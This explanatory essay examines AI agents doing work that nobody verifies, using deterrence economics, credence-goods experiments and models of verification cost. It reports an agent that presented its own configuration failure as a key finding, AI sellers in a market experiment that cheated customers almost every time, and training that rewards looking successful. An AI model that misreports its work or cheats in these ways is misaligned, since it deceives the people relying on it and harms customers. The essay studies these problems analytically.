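# AI automation of work whose quality nobody in the organization checks

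## What unchecked work is and how its errors can be counted

Unchecked work is work whose correctness nobody in the organization tests, either before or after someone uses it. Much office work is unchecked, including reports, reviews, summaries and forecasts that people act on or file without finding out whether they are right. AI systems now produce many of the same kinds of documents. The fair comparison for their errors is with the errors people make in the same work when it is equally unchecked, because that work was not perfect either.

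In an invented example, an analyst at a mid-sized lender prepares the quarterly risk report by querying the loan database, copying the figures into last quarter's template and writing twenty pages around them. The query leaves out the loans of a subsidiary that the lender bought in the spring, so the report puts commercial property at 18% of all loans, under the internal limit of 20%, when the true share is 23%. The analyst's manager reads the draft, fixes two sentences and asks for a clearer chart. The chief risk officer reads the summary page and approves the report. The board's risk committee receives it in a 300-page pack and spends five minutes on it, and the company secretary files it. None of the people who handle the report reruns the query.

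The principal is the person or body that the work is done for and that bears its consequences. Here the principal is the lender, and the committee acts on its behalf. Verification means testing whether an output is correct, which is different from reading or approving it. Comparing the query with the full loan ledger would have been verification. *The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, similarly says that a verifier has to understand the work well enough to challenge it and that a routine approval click does not count.

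*Automation and Validation*, a post on John D. Cook's website, describes consistency checks, such as confirming that a transaction's inputs equal its outputs, as necessary but not sufficient. The analyst's tables would pass such a check because the loans missing from the columns are also missing from the total.

A material error is one that would change a decision or harm someone who relied on the output. A misspelled name in the risk report is not material, but the 18% figure is if the committee would have stopped new property lending on seeing the correct figure of 23%. The detection rate is the share of material errors that someone finds.

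### Four ways in which work goes untested

Some reports have no readers. An error in one of them has no effect until somebody copies the figure from the archive into another document, perhaps years later. If an AI agent takes over such a report, the principal loses little except what the analyst learned about the loan book by writing it.

In other cases people read the report but do not test it. Reading catches only errors that clash with something the reader already knows. For example, a committee member who remembers the subsidiary may ask where its loans are. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, describes an office worker who asks an AI assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, skims a confident answer with legal citations, and sends an email based on it. The example is hypothetical, and the essay credits three AI tools as co-authors, so it is not evidence of how often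 this happens. It does show why reading can fail completely, because a worker who does not know contract law has nothing to compare the answer with.

A third situation arises when people judge the work only by proxies, which are easily observed features, such as length, polish or punctuality, that they use in place of quality. The manager who asked for a clearer chart was using one. Fahn and Li, writing for the University of Hong Kong's Centre for AI, Management and Organization, argue that length, polish and coherence used to be "imperfect but informative signals of effort", but no longer are because AI makes fluent memos and analyses easy to produce. The argument is plausible, though effort was only a rough guide to correctness, since the analyst may have worked hard on the report with the missing subsidiary.

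Some work can be tested only by later events. Outcome feedback is information from these events about whether the work was right, and the feedback delay is the time between finishing the work and getting that information. If property prices fall two years later and the lender loses more than its reports implied, the board may go back and find the gap in the query. If prices hold, the error stays in the query. Even a fall in prices is ambiguous evidence, because losses can be heavy after a correct report or light after a wrong one.

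Sources differ on how reliably later outcomes expose errors. The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation holds that an important missed error eventually surfaces through rework, client pushback or audit failures. That fits a consultant's analysis, which goes to a client, better than it fits an internal report. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more guarded in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute on using AI to do AI safety research. They agree that later work or real-world behaviour exposes earlier mistakes in most domains, but say this works better in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, than in psychology, where they are not. In AI safety research, they expect it to fail where it matters most, since an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous system before anyone notices the mistake.

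A document can be in several of these situations at once. The lender's manager judged the report by proxies, the committee read it without testing it, and later events in the property market may or may not show whether it was right.

### Counting the errors that nobody finds

Three quantities determine how many errors stay undetected:

undetected errors = volume × error rate × (1 − detection rate)

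Volume is the number of outputs, and the error rate is the share of them that contain a material error. For simplicity, each output is counted as having at most one error. The equation is true by definition, so any dispute must be about the numbers that go into it.

Auditors define risk in a similar way. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of listed companies in the United States. Its *AS 1101* (2010) defines audit risk as the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on materially misstated accounts. This depends on the risk that the accounts contain a material misstatement and the risk that the auditor's procedures miss it. An older standard in the PCAOB archive describes these as adverse events "occurring jointly". Multiplying the two risks makes sense because someone has to make the error and everyone after that has to miss it.

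Students learn a version with three factors, which Fieldguide, a vendor of audit software, gives as inherent risk × control risk × detection risk. Inherent risk is the chance of an error before any controls operate. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls neither prevent the error nor find it in time. For the lender's property figure, control risk and detection risk were both close to 1, because no control caught the faulty query and no auditor tested it.

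An example with invented numbers shows how the terms interact. People write 1,000 reports a year, and 10% contain a material error. Colleagues verify 200 of the reports, chosen at random, and catch half of the errors in them. Those 200 include about 20 faulty reports, so the colleagues catch about 10 errors, and about 90 of the 100 stay undetected. The detection rate is therefore about 10%, far below the 50% for the reports they verify. Now suppose AI writes the reports with an error rate of 4%, and the same colleagues still verify 200.

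| Who writes | Reports | With a material error | Caught | Undetected | Undetected per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| AI, same volume | 1,000 | 40 | 4 | 36 | 36 |
| AI, triple volume | 3,000 | 120 | 4 | 116 | about 39 |

At the same volume, AI leaves fewer than half as many undetected errors as people did. When the volume triples to 3,000 reports, AI leaves more undetected errors in total, although each report is more likely to be right. The totals are equal at about 2,350 AI reports. To leave no more undetected errors in 3,000 reports than people left at the original volume, the AI's error rate would have to fall to about 3.1%.

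Someone who reads a single report is better off with AI at either volume. At triple volume the organization has more hidden errors than before, but it also has 2,880 sound reports instead of 900, which is a gain if the extra reports were needed. The column of caught errors could badly mislead a manager. It falls from 10 to 4 in both AI rows, so a manager who tracks only caught errors sees the same improvement whether hidden errors have dropped to 36 or risen to 116.

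In practice the three factors are not independent. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where errors have serious consequences, draws on earlier research in which human inspectors missed a disproportionate share of rare targets. More accurate output makes errors rarer, so checkers may miss a larger share of those that remain. Bowkis and colleagues add that reviewers under pressure to check a lot of AI output may catch fewer errors.

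How much harm this does depends on how good the checking was to begin with. Suppose a firm verifies all 1,000 reports and catches 80% of the errors, leaving 20 undetected when humans write the reports. If AI cuts the error rate from 10% to 4% but the checkers' catch rate also halves, to 40%, then 24 errors go undetected, more than with human writers. In the earlier example, where colleagues verify only 200 of 1,000 reports, halving the catch rate raises the number of undetected AI errors from 36 to 38. When nobody was checking the work, there is little vigilance to lose, so the comparison between AI and human work depends mainly on volume and error rate.

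Nobody knows the error rate of wholly unchecked work. A year in which no errors came to light could mean that the analyst made none or that the committee never looked for them. To estimate the error rate, someone has to redo a random sample of finished work. The detection rate can be estimated by planting errors on purpose, which researchers call seeded errors, and counting how many the checkers find.

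Both methods work only if someone can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is not always possible. A hard-to-check task has no quick test of success, and even experts' judgment on it is unreliable. For example, anyone who looks can easily establish whether the query left out a subsidiary, but there may be no way to test this year whether the lender is taking too much risk.

### What AI agents do in late 2026

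AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with many steps, now do a wide range of office and software work. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can fill in forms, update customer records, organize calendars, research the web and write up the results, and build applications and check that they work, as tbreak reported. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, produces slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow templates and field conventions more closely, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Readers who judge work by proxies also look at how well it follows a template. AI models' judgment lags behind these skills. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom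 America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The research organization Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own working week and graded them by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Models had already become good enough at basic charts for Epoch to automate part of that work. A second round in November 2026 included the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but still no model met the employee standard, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*.

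One failure from the October round closely resembles the lender's missing subsidiary. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Epoch's staff caught the mistake because they were grading the work. Hong and colleagues write that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs if an employee had submitted it. That comparison assumes someone reviews employees' work, so the test doesn't show how the models compare with people whose reports are archived without review.

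The errors that remain may also be getting harder to see. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judged that Fable 5.2 is often at expert level and that its gaps are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". This is one experienced user's impression, but if it is right, people who skim the work will catch fewer errors than they used to.

### Four questions to keep apart

Whether AI makes unchecked work better or worse depends on several things that researchers have to measure separately. One is how often AI makes material errors, compared with people who did the same work with equally little checking. Another is what share of those errors anyone finds, and whether that share changes when AI, rather than a person, does the work.

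An error count doesn't measure harm, because it treats all errors alike. The one error in the property figure could cost the lender a great deal, even if a hundred errors in reports that nobody opens cost nothing.

An organization may learn from the errors that later events expose, but only after a delay. If the delay is two years, the organization in the worked example issues 2,000 human reports before it gets any feedback, or 6,000 if AI triples the output. At the error rates assumed there, 200 of the 2,000 reports would be faulty, or 240 of the 6,000, all finished before anyone had a reason to fix the query.

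## Why organizations leave work unchecked, and what has kept its quality up

Organizations leave work unchecked because checking is expensive and because they want many documents for reasons other than accuracy. Economists and sociologists developed both explanations decades ago. They also explained why people often take care over work that nobody is likely to check, and much of that explanation depends on the worker having something to lose.

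### The cost of finding out

Alchian and Demsetz (1972), in *Production, Information Costs, and Economic Organization*, used the example of two men lifting heavy cargo into a truck together. Anyone can weigh the cargo, but nobody can tell from the total how much each man contributed, so each can slacken while the other bears part of the loss. They called measuring each person's contribution "metering". Their solution was a supervisor who watches the team and keeps whatever is left after wages, and so gains by watching well. They recognized that this suits some work better than other work. A supervisor can direct dockers without loading the truck, but would have to prepare much of a lawyer's case to direct it in detail.

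The lender's risk report is more like the legal case. The manager has to rerun the query to verify the property figure, which uses up much of the saving from delegating the report.

When checking is expensive, it makes sense to check selectively. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) works out when to check if one party to a contract knows how much a project earned and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. The best simple contract resembles a loan. The borrower owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits only when the borrower reports earning too little to pay it. This works because a borrower who pays the fixed sum gains nothing by lying about how much the project earned. Townsend also noted that random audits can do better than a fixed rule.

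The general lesson is to check the reports that whoever writes them would gain by falsifying. In a loan, those are the reports of bad news. In an internal risk report, they are more likely to be the reassuring ones, since a figure under the limit lets everyone keep lending. A risk committee that questions only alarming figures, and so accepts 18% against a limit of 20%, therefore applies Townsend's rule the wrong way round.

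Sometimes the buyer can't judge the quality of the work at any reasonable price. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, called such qualities credence qualities. Buyers can judge clothes before they buy them and wine once they drink it, but a patient who has had an appendix removed usually can't tell whether it was diseased. The surgeon can tell, but also earned the fee for removing it. Much professional advice works this way, because the person who says what the client needs also sells it.

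Employers can try to get round the problem by rewarding whatever is cheap to measure. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why this can backfire when a job has several tasks, or one task with several dimensions. One of their illustrations was the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which may lead teachers to neglect whatever the tests leave out. In a simplified version of their model, where the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for an extra hour on the measured task is

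bonus = B₁ − k × B₂

Here B₁ is the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of an hour on the unmeasured task, and k is the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each extra hour on the measured one. Suppose an extra hour on the punctuality and layout of the risk report is worth $30 to the lender, an hour spent tracing where the figures come from is worth $80, and each extra hour on layout takes half an hour from tracing. The formula gives 30 − 0.5 × 80, or −$10, so the lender should pay a flat salary with no bonus for punctuality and layout. That only makes sense if the analyst will do some tracing without extra pay, so the result depends a good deal on the analyst's own standards.

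### Documents that organizations want for other reasons

These economic accounts assume that the principal wants to know whether the work is right. In *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), Feldman and March doubted that this is always true. They observed that organizations collect far more information than they use, ask for more while ignoring what they have, and gather much of it after making the decision it was supposed to inform. Ordinary incentives explain some of this. Critics are more likely to blame a manager for deciding with too little information than with too much, and the department that requests a report often doesn't pay for it. But Feldman and March also thought that gathering information is a way to show competence in a society that values reasoned choice, and a report can serve that purpose even if nobody reads it.

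Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) argued that some organizations have good reason to avoid checking their work. Schools, hospitals and government agencies produce things that are hard to appraise. They survive by having the departments, programs and credentials that society expects of them, whether or not these work well. Close inspection would harm them, because it "merely makes public a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So they separate their formal structure from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers hand the work to professionals and leave them alone. Goals become vague, and hospitals count patients treated rather than patients cured.

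Such an organization is held together by what Meyer and Rowan called the "logic of confidence and good faith", in which everyone assumes that everyone else is doing the job properly. A real inspection would violate that assumption and lower morale, so inspection becomes ceremonial. People can point to an inspection that took place, but it puts nobody's competence in question. The approvals on the lender's risk report fit this description, since the board can show them to a regulator even though nobody tested the property figure.

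Meyer and Rowan did not regard this as fraud. They thought that people who publicly commit themselves to an organization also commit themselves to "making things work out backstage", by coordinating informally and fixing problems before they become embarrassing. In their theoretical essay, they propose hypotheses for others to test, but they do not measure how much backstage repair goes on or take a position on whether decoupled organizations serve society well or badly. If they are right, an organization can go without inspection partly because its staff fix problems without recording it.

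Two later writers sorted organizations by what managers can observe. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, asked whether managers understand how effort produces results and whether they can measure those results. Wilson (1989), in *Bureaucracy*, asked whether managers in government agencies can see what their staff do and what difference it makes. The two schemes don't match exactly, but they fit in one table.

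| | Managers can judge the results | Managers can't judge the results |
|---|---|---|
| **Managers can follow the work** | Rules or targets (Ouchi); a tax office (Wilson) | Rules about procedure (Ouchi); a peacetime army (Wilson) |
| **Managers can't follow the work** | Targets for results (Ouchi); an army at war (Wilson) | Shared values and careful hiring (Ouchi); a school (Wilson) |

Unchecked work by experts mostly belongs in the bottom right cell. Ouchi's example for that cell was a research laboratory, which can't prescribe the steps to a discovery or measure a scientist's output year by year. Instead, the laboratory hires people who have spent years absorbing the standards of their field and then trusts them, a method of control Ouchi called a clan. A firm that gives this kind of work to an AI agent is automating a job that went unchecked because the firm trusted the people who did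 it.

### How a small chance of a check can keep people careful

Trust is rarely the only thing at work, because most employees face some chance that someone will look. Let g be what a worker gains by being careless, for instance the value of the time saved, and assume that carelessness always leaves a fault in the work. Let p be the chance that someone checks the work, q the chance that a check finds the fault, and F what the worker loses if it does. A worker who weighs only gains and losses will take care if

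p × q × F ≥ g

The left side is the expected loss from being careless. Economists have used conditions of this kind since Becker (1968) applied the idea to crime in *Crime and Punishment*.

Suppose carelessness saves the analyst $200 of effort on each report, a check finds half of all faults, and being caught costs the analyst $20,000. Checking 2% of reports is then enough to remove the incentive to be careless, since 200 ÷ (0.5 × 20,000) = 0.02.

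These checks find few faults. If people write 1,000 careless reports, checking 2% of them covers 20 reports and finds about 10 faults, a detection rate of 1%. Almost all the benefit comes from faults that people avoid because their work might be checked. A manager who judged the scheme by the errors it caught would probably cancel it.

The share of reports the lender has to check is sensitive to these numbers. If a check finds only one fault in ten, the lender has to check 10% of reports. If the analyst can easily get another job and stands to lose only $2,000, it has to check 20%. If F is below $400, even checking every report won't deter carelessness, because q × F is then less than $200.

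Employers can seldom fine anyone $20,000, but Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, explained how dismissal can serve as the penalty instead. Dismissed workers lose money if the job paid more than they could get elsewhere, or if finding another job takes time. At a salary of $5,000 a month, four months out of work costs the analyst $20,000.

The condition covers carelessness that saves effort, but some errors have other causes. An analyst who has never heard of the subsidiary saves no effort by leaving it out. The threat of dismissal may make that analyst look harder for gaps, but it won't help if the analyst has no way of finding out about the subsidiary. The condition also assumes that workers know p. Workers who overestimate p will take care even when checks are rarer than the condition requires, and so will workers who strongly dislike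 risk.

### Norms, reputation, liability and colleagues

Other pressures each change one term in the condition. If a professional would be ashamed of writing a careless report, that shame offsets g by some amount m, so the condition becomes p × q × F ≥ g − m. If m is at least as large as g, the professional takes care even if nobody checks. Reputation increases F, because a professional whose fault comes to light loses future clients as well as the present job. Legal liability also increases F and may compensate whoever the error harmed. Colleagues who happen to notice a gap, such as the missing subsidiary, raise p at no cost to the principal.

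*The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) compared several of these pressures in a laboratory experiment with 936 people. Some participants played sellers and others played customers, who had either a big problem or a small one. Only the seller knew which problem the customer had. An expensive treatment, which cost the seller 6 units, solved either problem, and a cheap one, which cost 2, solved only the small problem. A seller who gave the cheap treatment to a customer with a big problem therefore saved 4 units, which is g in the deterrence condition.

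With no safeguards, sellers undertreated customers with big problems 53% of the time. Self-interest alone would have led them to do it every time, so something like a norm was restraining many of them. That restraint wasn't enough to sustain the market. Customers traded in only 45% of rounds and earned less on average than if they had stayed out. Reputation alone didn't reduce undertreatment, which was 56% when customers could recognize sellers they had dealt with before. Competition between sellers lowered prices, but undertreatment was 73%.

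Liability made the largest difference. In the rounds with liability, the rules of the game made undertreatment impossible by forcing sellers to solve the customer's problem, and trade rose to 82%. The experiment therefore shows the effect of perfectly enforced liability and doesn't test how well real courts enforce it. Erlei (2025) points out in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* that enforcement in real markets for expert services is imperfect.

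The experiment probably overstates the effect of reputation too. Customers learned from their earnings after each round whether the seller had solved their problem, and 57% traded again after adequate treatment, compared with 32% after undertreatment. The lender's committee gets no such feedback. Dulleck and colleagues cite experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran in which reputation did improve quality, but buyers in those experiments could see the quality of what they had bought after buying it. Reputation protects quality only if somebody finds the faults, so it is weakest for work that nobody checks.

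### The same pressures on an AI worker

An AI agent has no salary, career or job to lose. If the lender's analyst is an AI agent, F is zero for the agent itself, so the left side of the deterrence condition is zero however often the lender checks. A 2% check that keeps a human analyst careful does not make the AI more careful, and the check finds only about 1% of the faults.

The lender can still learn something from the check, but 20 reports are a small sample. If 10% of the AI's reports are faulty and a check finds half of the faults, there is a 36% chance that 20 checks find nothing. If 4% are faulty, the chance is 67%. The lender therefore learns little from a clean result about which error rate it has. An organization with 100,000 AI outputs a year can learn more, because checking 2% of them would turn up about 100 faults at the 10% rate and 40 at the 4% rate. It can also do more with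 each fault it finds, since a corrected instruction applies to every later report, whereas a warning to one analyst may not reach the others.

Deterrence may be unnecessary for an AI agent. It doesn't get tired or want to go home, so g may be zero as well, and then the condition holds without any checks. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes a similar point in discussing the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Bonuses and penalties work through self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. AI agents often fail because they lack competence, as when a customer service agent gives wrong information about an unfamiliar policy, and a penalty wouldn't prevent that. Kolt also warns against building in self-interest to make penalties work, because an agent that cared about its own money would have conflicts of interest that it doesn't have now.

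This is a strong reply about laziness, but g can be positive for other reasons. Training can reward a model for finishing quickly or for looking successful, which gives it the equivalent of a motive to cut corners. How often this happens depends on the training, and is discussed later. The vendor also has a motive, because a model that does less work on each report uses less computing and so costs less to run.

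There is direct evidence that an AI model can behave as if g were positive. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) ran the same kind of market with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025, in all the roles. Four AI sellers competed for four AI customers, in some versions over 16 rounds. When the prompt gave sellers no particular objective, they undertreated almost every time. Competing human sellers undertreated in 73% of cases, or 64% if customers could recognize them. Recognition reduced the AI sellers' undertreatment by only about six percentage points. The AI customers did little to enforce honesty because they kept buying as long as prices were low.

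Erlei and Meub then changed one sentence of the prompt. AI sellers whose only objective was to maximize the combined payoff of seller and customer almost never cheated. Those whose objective was fairness rarely undertreated, though they often sold the expensive treatment to customers with small problems. The human sellers' behavior lay between these extremes. An instruction can therefore restrain an AI seller as professional norms restrain a person, and in this game it did so more completely. In the deterrence condition, this means that an instruction can raise m above g.

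The experiment doesn't show that AI agents cheat their employers by default. The prompt told GPT-5.1 to act as a participant with its own payoff and to find a strategy, and the model had information that the other players were AI agents. An agent writing a risk report has no payoff of its own. The finding that applies to such work is that the behavior depended strongly on the stated objective.

A principal can also read an AI agent's instructions, but can't read an analyst's conscience. In experiments with human customers, Erlei let human sellers hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its objective. Most sellers delegated, and many had the model maximize the combined payoff rather than only their own. When customers could see the chosen objective, these sellers won most of the business, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. When customers couldn't see it, the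 improvement disappeared. An employer that writes its own agent's instructions is like the customers who could see the objective. It is closer to the customers who couldn't when it comes to whatever the vendor trained into the model beforehand.

A vendor's reputation should in one respect be more effective than an analyst's at keeping quality up, because many customers can pool their checks. If 1,000 customers each check 20 reports from the same model and compare results, they have 20,000 checks between them, more than any employer would make of one person's work. But this depends on customers checking the reports and publishing what they find. If none of them check, the vendor's reputation will rest on the qualities they can see without checking.

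Liability falls on people. The leading American summary of agency law treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", as Kolt notes, though some legal scholars think capable AI agents should change that. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a principal who doesn't take reasonable care in supervising an agent can be liable for negligent supervision, which could make the user responsible. The chief risk officer who signs an AI-written report therefore still has a job, a reputation and possibly assets to lose.

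The signatory's position differs from the analyst's, however. An analyst who writes carelessly creates a fault. A signatory who skips verification gets into trouble only if the AI's report happened to be wrong. If e is the AI's error rate, the signatory's condition is

p × q × e × F ≥ g

where g is now the cost of verifying a report. Keep g at $200, q at 0.5 and F at $20,000, and let e be 4%. The organization would then have to check half of all reports to make signatories verify them, compared with 2% before. If the AI's error rate falls to 1%, even checking every report is not enough. The more accurate the AI becomes, the less a signatory risks by signing unread. That can be the right decision for the principal too. If verification costs $200 and finds half of the errors, then at an error rate of 4% it pays for itself only when an error costs more than $10,000 on average. For reports where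 errors cost more than that, the organization can restore the incentive by checking whether the signatory did the verification, for example by asking for the rerun query, and penalizing its absence whether or not the report was wrong.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that holding humans accountable will solve only a small share of the problems that AI agents cause, and that the law should be able to sanction the agents themselves. This would require "thick identity", a way to divide AI systems into separate agents with stable and coherent goals. For the risk report, it is hard to say whether the agent would be the model, the lender's configured version of it, or the single run that produced the document. A sanction would also need an agent that minds being sanctioned, so Kolt's objection to building in self-interest applies here too. For office work with a named human signatory, changing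 the signatory's incentives looks much easier.

Pressure from colleagues is the kind that an organization is most likely to remove without noticing, because it is in nobody's job description. When one AI agent queries the database, fills in the template and drafts the summary, fewer people handle the figures before they reach the committee, and some of the backstage repair that Meyer and Rowan described no longer happens. The lender could use a second AI agent to look for gaps in every report at little cost. But if both agents run on the same model, they will tend to make correlated errors, meaning mistakes on the same items. And if the second agent has only the loan database to work from, it is no more likely than the first to take into account the subsidiary that the lender bought in the spring.

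## Economic models of AI work that outruns checking

Several economists have modeled what happens when AI makes work much cheaper to produce but leaves it about as expensive to check. They ask how much work firms will then leave unchecked and what harm will follow. Catalini, Hui and Wu published the broadest of these models, which covers the whole economy, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* in February 2026. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can.

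### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Every task in the model has two costs. The cost to automate is the task's difficulty divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge, so it falls as either grows. A firm automates the task when this cost is below the wage, w. The other cost is

cost to verify = w × feedback delay ÷ experience

where experience belongs to the person checking. The firm verifies the AI's output only if this cost is below a budget, B, the most it will pay to check the task.

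Suppose w is 100, the checker's experience is 10 and B is 60. Verifying a task costs 100 × 1 ÷ 10 = 10 if its result becomes clear after one month, and 120 if that takes 12 months. If AI can do both tasks for less than 100, the firm automates both but verifies only the first, because verifying the second would cost more than B. The two thresholds, w for automation and B for verification, divide all tasks into four zones.

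| | Verifying costs less than B | Verifying costs more than B |
|---|---|---|
| **AI costs less than w** | Safe Industrial Zone: AI does the work and people verify it | Runaway Risk Zone: AI does the work and nobody verifies it |
| **AI costs more than w** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work and others can verify it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work and nobody can afford to verify it |

Unchecked human work that costs too much to verify belongs in the Pure Tacit Zone. When AI gets cheap enough, such work moves into the Runaway Risk Zone and stays unchecked.

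The verifiable share, s_v, is the size of the Safe Industrial Zone. Suppose an economy has 100 equal tasks, AI is cheaper than people for 50 of them, and people can afford to verify 30 of those 50. The verifiable share is then 30% if measured against all tasks, or 60% if measured against the tasks that AI does. Catalini and colleagues use the second measure when they calculate harm.

The paper also defines a measurability gap, which is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. This measure can be misleading. If AI can do 50 of 100 tasks cheaply, and people can afford to verify 30 of those and 40 of the rest, the gap is 50% − 70%, or −20%, even though AI is doing 20 tasks that nobody verifies. The paper acknowledges this but argues that the gap tracks the risk well enough once AI can do nearly everything.

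The harm itself is a "leak" of resources into work that looks finished but isn't what anyone wanted:

X_A = (1 − τ)(1 − s_v)L_a

L_a is the amount of AI labor, and τ is alignment, which measures how closely the AI's work follows human intent on a scale from 0 to 1. With 1,000 units of AI labor, a verifiable share of 0.6 and alignment of 0.9, 400 units go unverified and a tenth of those, 40 units, leak.

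An extension of the model lets firms choose B, and raising it shrinks the leak. At these values, raising the verifiable share by one percentage point removes one unit of leak, so a firm that must pay $500 for each leaked unit will spend up to $500 to gain that point. If alignment improves to 0.99, the firm will spend only up to $50, and if the losses fall entirely on other people, it will spend nothing. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms verify too little unless liability or insurance makes them pay for what leaks.

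### What unverified work is worth

In the example, the model counts the 600 verified units as productive labor and subtracts the 40 leaked units from the economy's resources. The other 360 units are unverified but do what people intended, and the model gives them no value. It counts human labor in full, verified or not. When a task moves from the Pure Tacit Zone to AI, its contribution to output therefore drops to zero, even if the AI does it as well as the person did.

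This is hard to defend for ordinary office work. In the invented figures used earlier, 4% of AI reports and 10% of human reports contained a material error. Unchecked AI reports are therefore worth having if the loss from a faulty one is less than 24 times the value of a sound one, since 96 ÷ 4 = 24. For human reports, the limit is 9 times. Verification also doesn't always add value. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites a fact-checking experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky in which AI alone did better than people and AI together.

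Catalini and colleagues could reply that AI errors are worse than human ones. An agent that pursues a measurable target may produce work that passes every available test and fails only in ways nobody checks, and thousands of copies may fail together. That is a reason to discount unverified AI work, perhaps heavily for some tasks, but not to value all of it at zero.

The leak formula can also understate harm, because it counts each misaligned unit as wasting only one unit of output. The error in the lender's property figure could cost far more than the report did to produce. By the paper's test, another unit of AI labor is worth adding if s_v times the product of a verified unit exceeds (1 − τ)(1 − s_v). In the example, (1 − τ)(1 − s_v) is 0.04, so adding AI labor is worthwhile as long as a verified unit produces more than about 0.07 units of output.

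### Whether checking gets cheaper too

In the formula, a longer feedback delay raises the cost to verify. But for the lender's report, a long delay doesn't make checking difficult. Property prices may take two years to expose the missing subsidiary, but someone could compare the query with the full loan ledger in an afternoon. The paper justifies including the delay on the grounds that whoever approves the work stays responsible for it until the result is known. That is a cost of bearing risk, and it doesn't stop anyone from testing the figure today. The formula fits corporate strategy, where there is no ledger to consult, much better than a loan report. The paper notes that some results, such as mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to find.

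Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, allows for cheap tests directly. If m is the share of checking that software can do at any volume, then

share checked = m + (1 − m) × (human checking capacity ÷ human checking needed)

up to a maximum of 1. Take the colleagues who can verify 200 reports a year. With no mechanical checks, tripling the output from 1,000 reports to 3,000 cuts the share they check from 20% to under 7%. If software can do half of the checking, the share falls only from 60% to 53%, and if it can do all of it, volume doesn't matter. The effect of cheap AI work on checking thus depends heavily on m, which differs from task to task. It is close to 1 for whether a spreadsheet adds up and close to 0 for whether a lender is taking too much risk.

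Firms can also reorganize work so that it needs fewer checks. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm hands a run of consecutive steps to AI, and the worker at the end bears the cost of verifying it. If checking the end product once costs less than checking every step, longer runs make verification cheaper, but the firm also relies more on that one check.

The cheapest option may be to have AI check AI. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to do this and expect it to backfire, through an equation in which alignment needs constant upkeep. Human oversight raises alignment and the measurability gap erodes it, until it settles at

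τ* = T ÷ (T + η × gap)

Here T is the share of human time spent steering and verifying, and η is how fast alignment erodes for a given gap. If the gap is zero or negative, alignment does not erode. With T at 0.45, η at 0.25 and a gap of 0.2, alignment settles at 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. If the gap doubles to 0.4, alignment settles at about 0.82, and the leak in the earlier example grows from 40 units to about 73, even if the verifiable share stays the same.

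An AI checker narrows the measured gap because it costs almost nothing. But its errors may be correlated with those of the AI it checks, so the model multiplies η by a penalty that it assumes to be much larger than 1. The paper has no measurement of this number, and the conclusion depends on it. Taken literally, if AI checking narrows the gap from 0.2 to 0.05, it lowers alignment only when the penalty is above 4. (Researchers have since measured how often AI models make the same mistakes, as a later section reports.)

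The paper also assumes that an unchecked AI model drifts from its principal's intentions. A model that nobody retrains doesn't drift merely because nobody is checking it, though its surroundings may change. The paper's mechanism is more plausible across generations of models, because later ones train partly on the output of earlier ones.

### Where future checkers come from

Checking takes experience, and people get much of it by doing the routine work that firms automate first. Catalini and colleagues call the resulting problem the "missing junior loop". In the simple version of their model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work or deliberate practice, and a fixed fraction of it fades each year. It settles at

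experience = (routine work + practice) ÷ yearly rate of loss

If people spend half of their time on routine work and lose 5% of their experience a year, experience settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.05 = 10. If AI then cuts routine work to a fifth of their time, experience falls toward 4. With the wage and budget from the first example, people could at first afford to verify tasks with a delay of up to six months, but eventually only those with a delay of up to 2.4 months. A task with a delay of five months becomes too expensive to verify only after about six and a half years. Practice on simulated cases could prevent the loss if it filled the 30% of people's time that routine work no longer takes.

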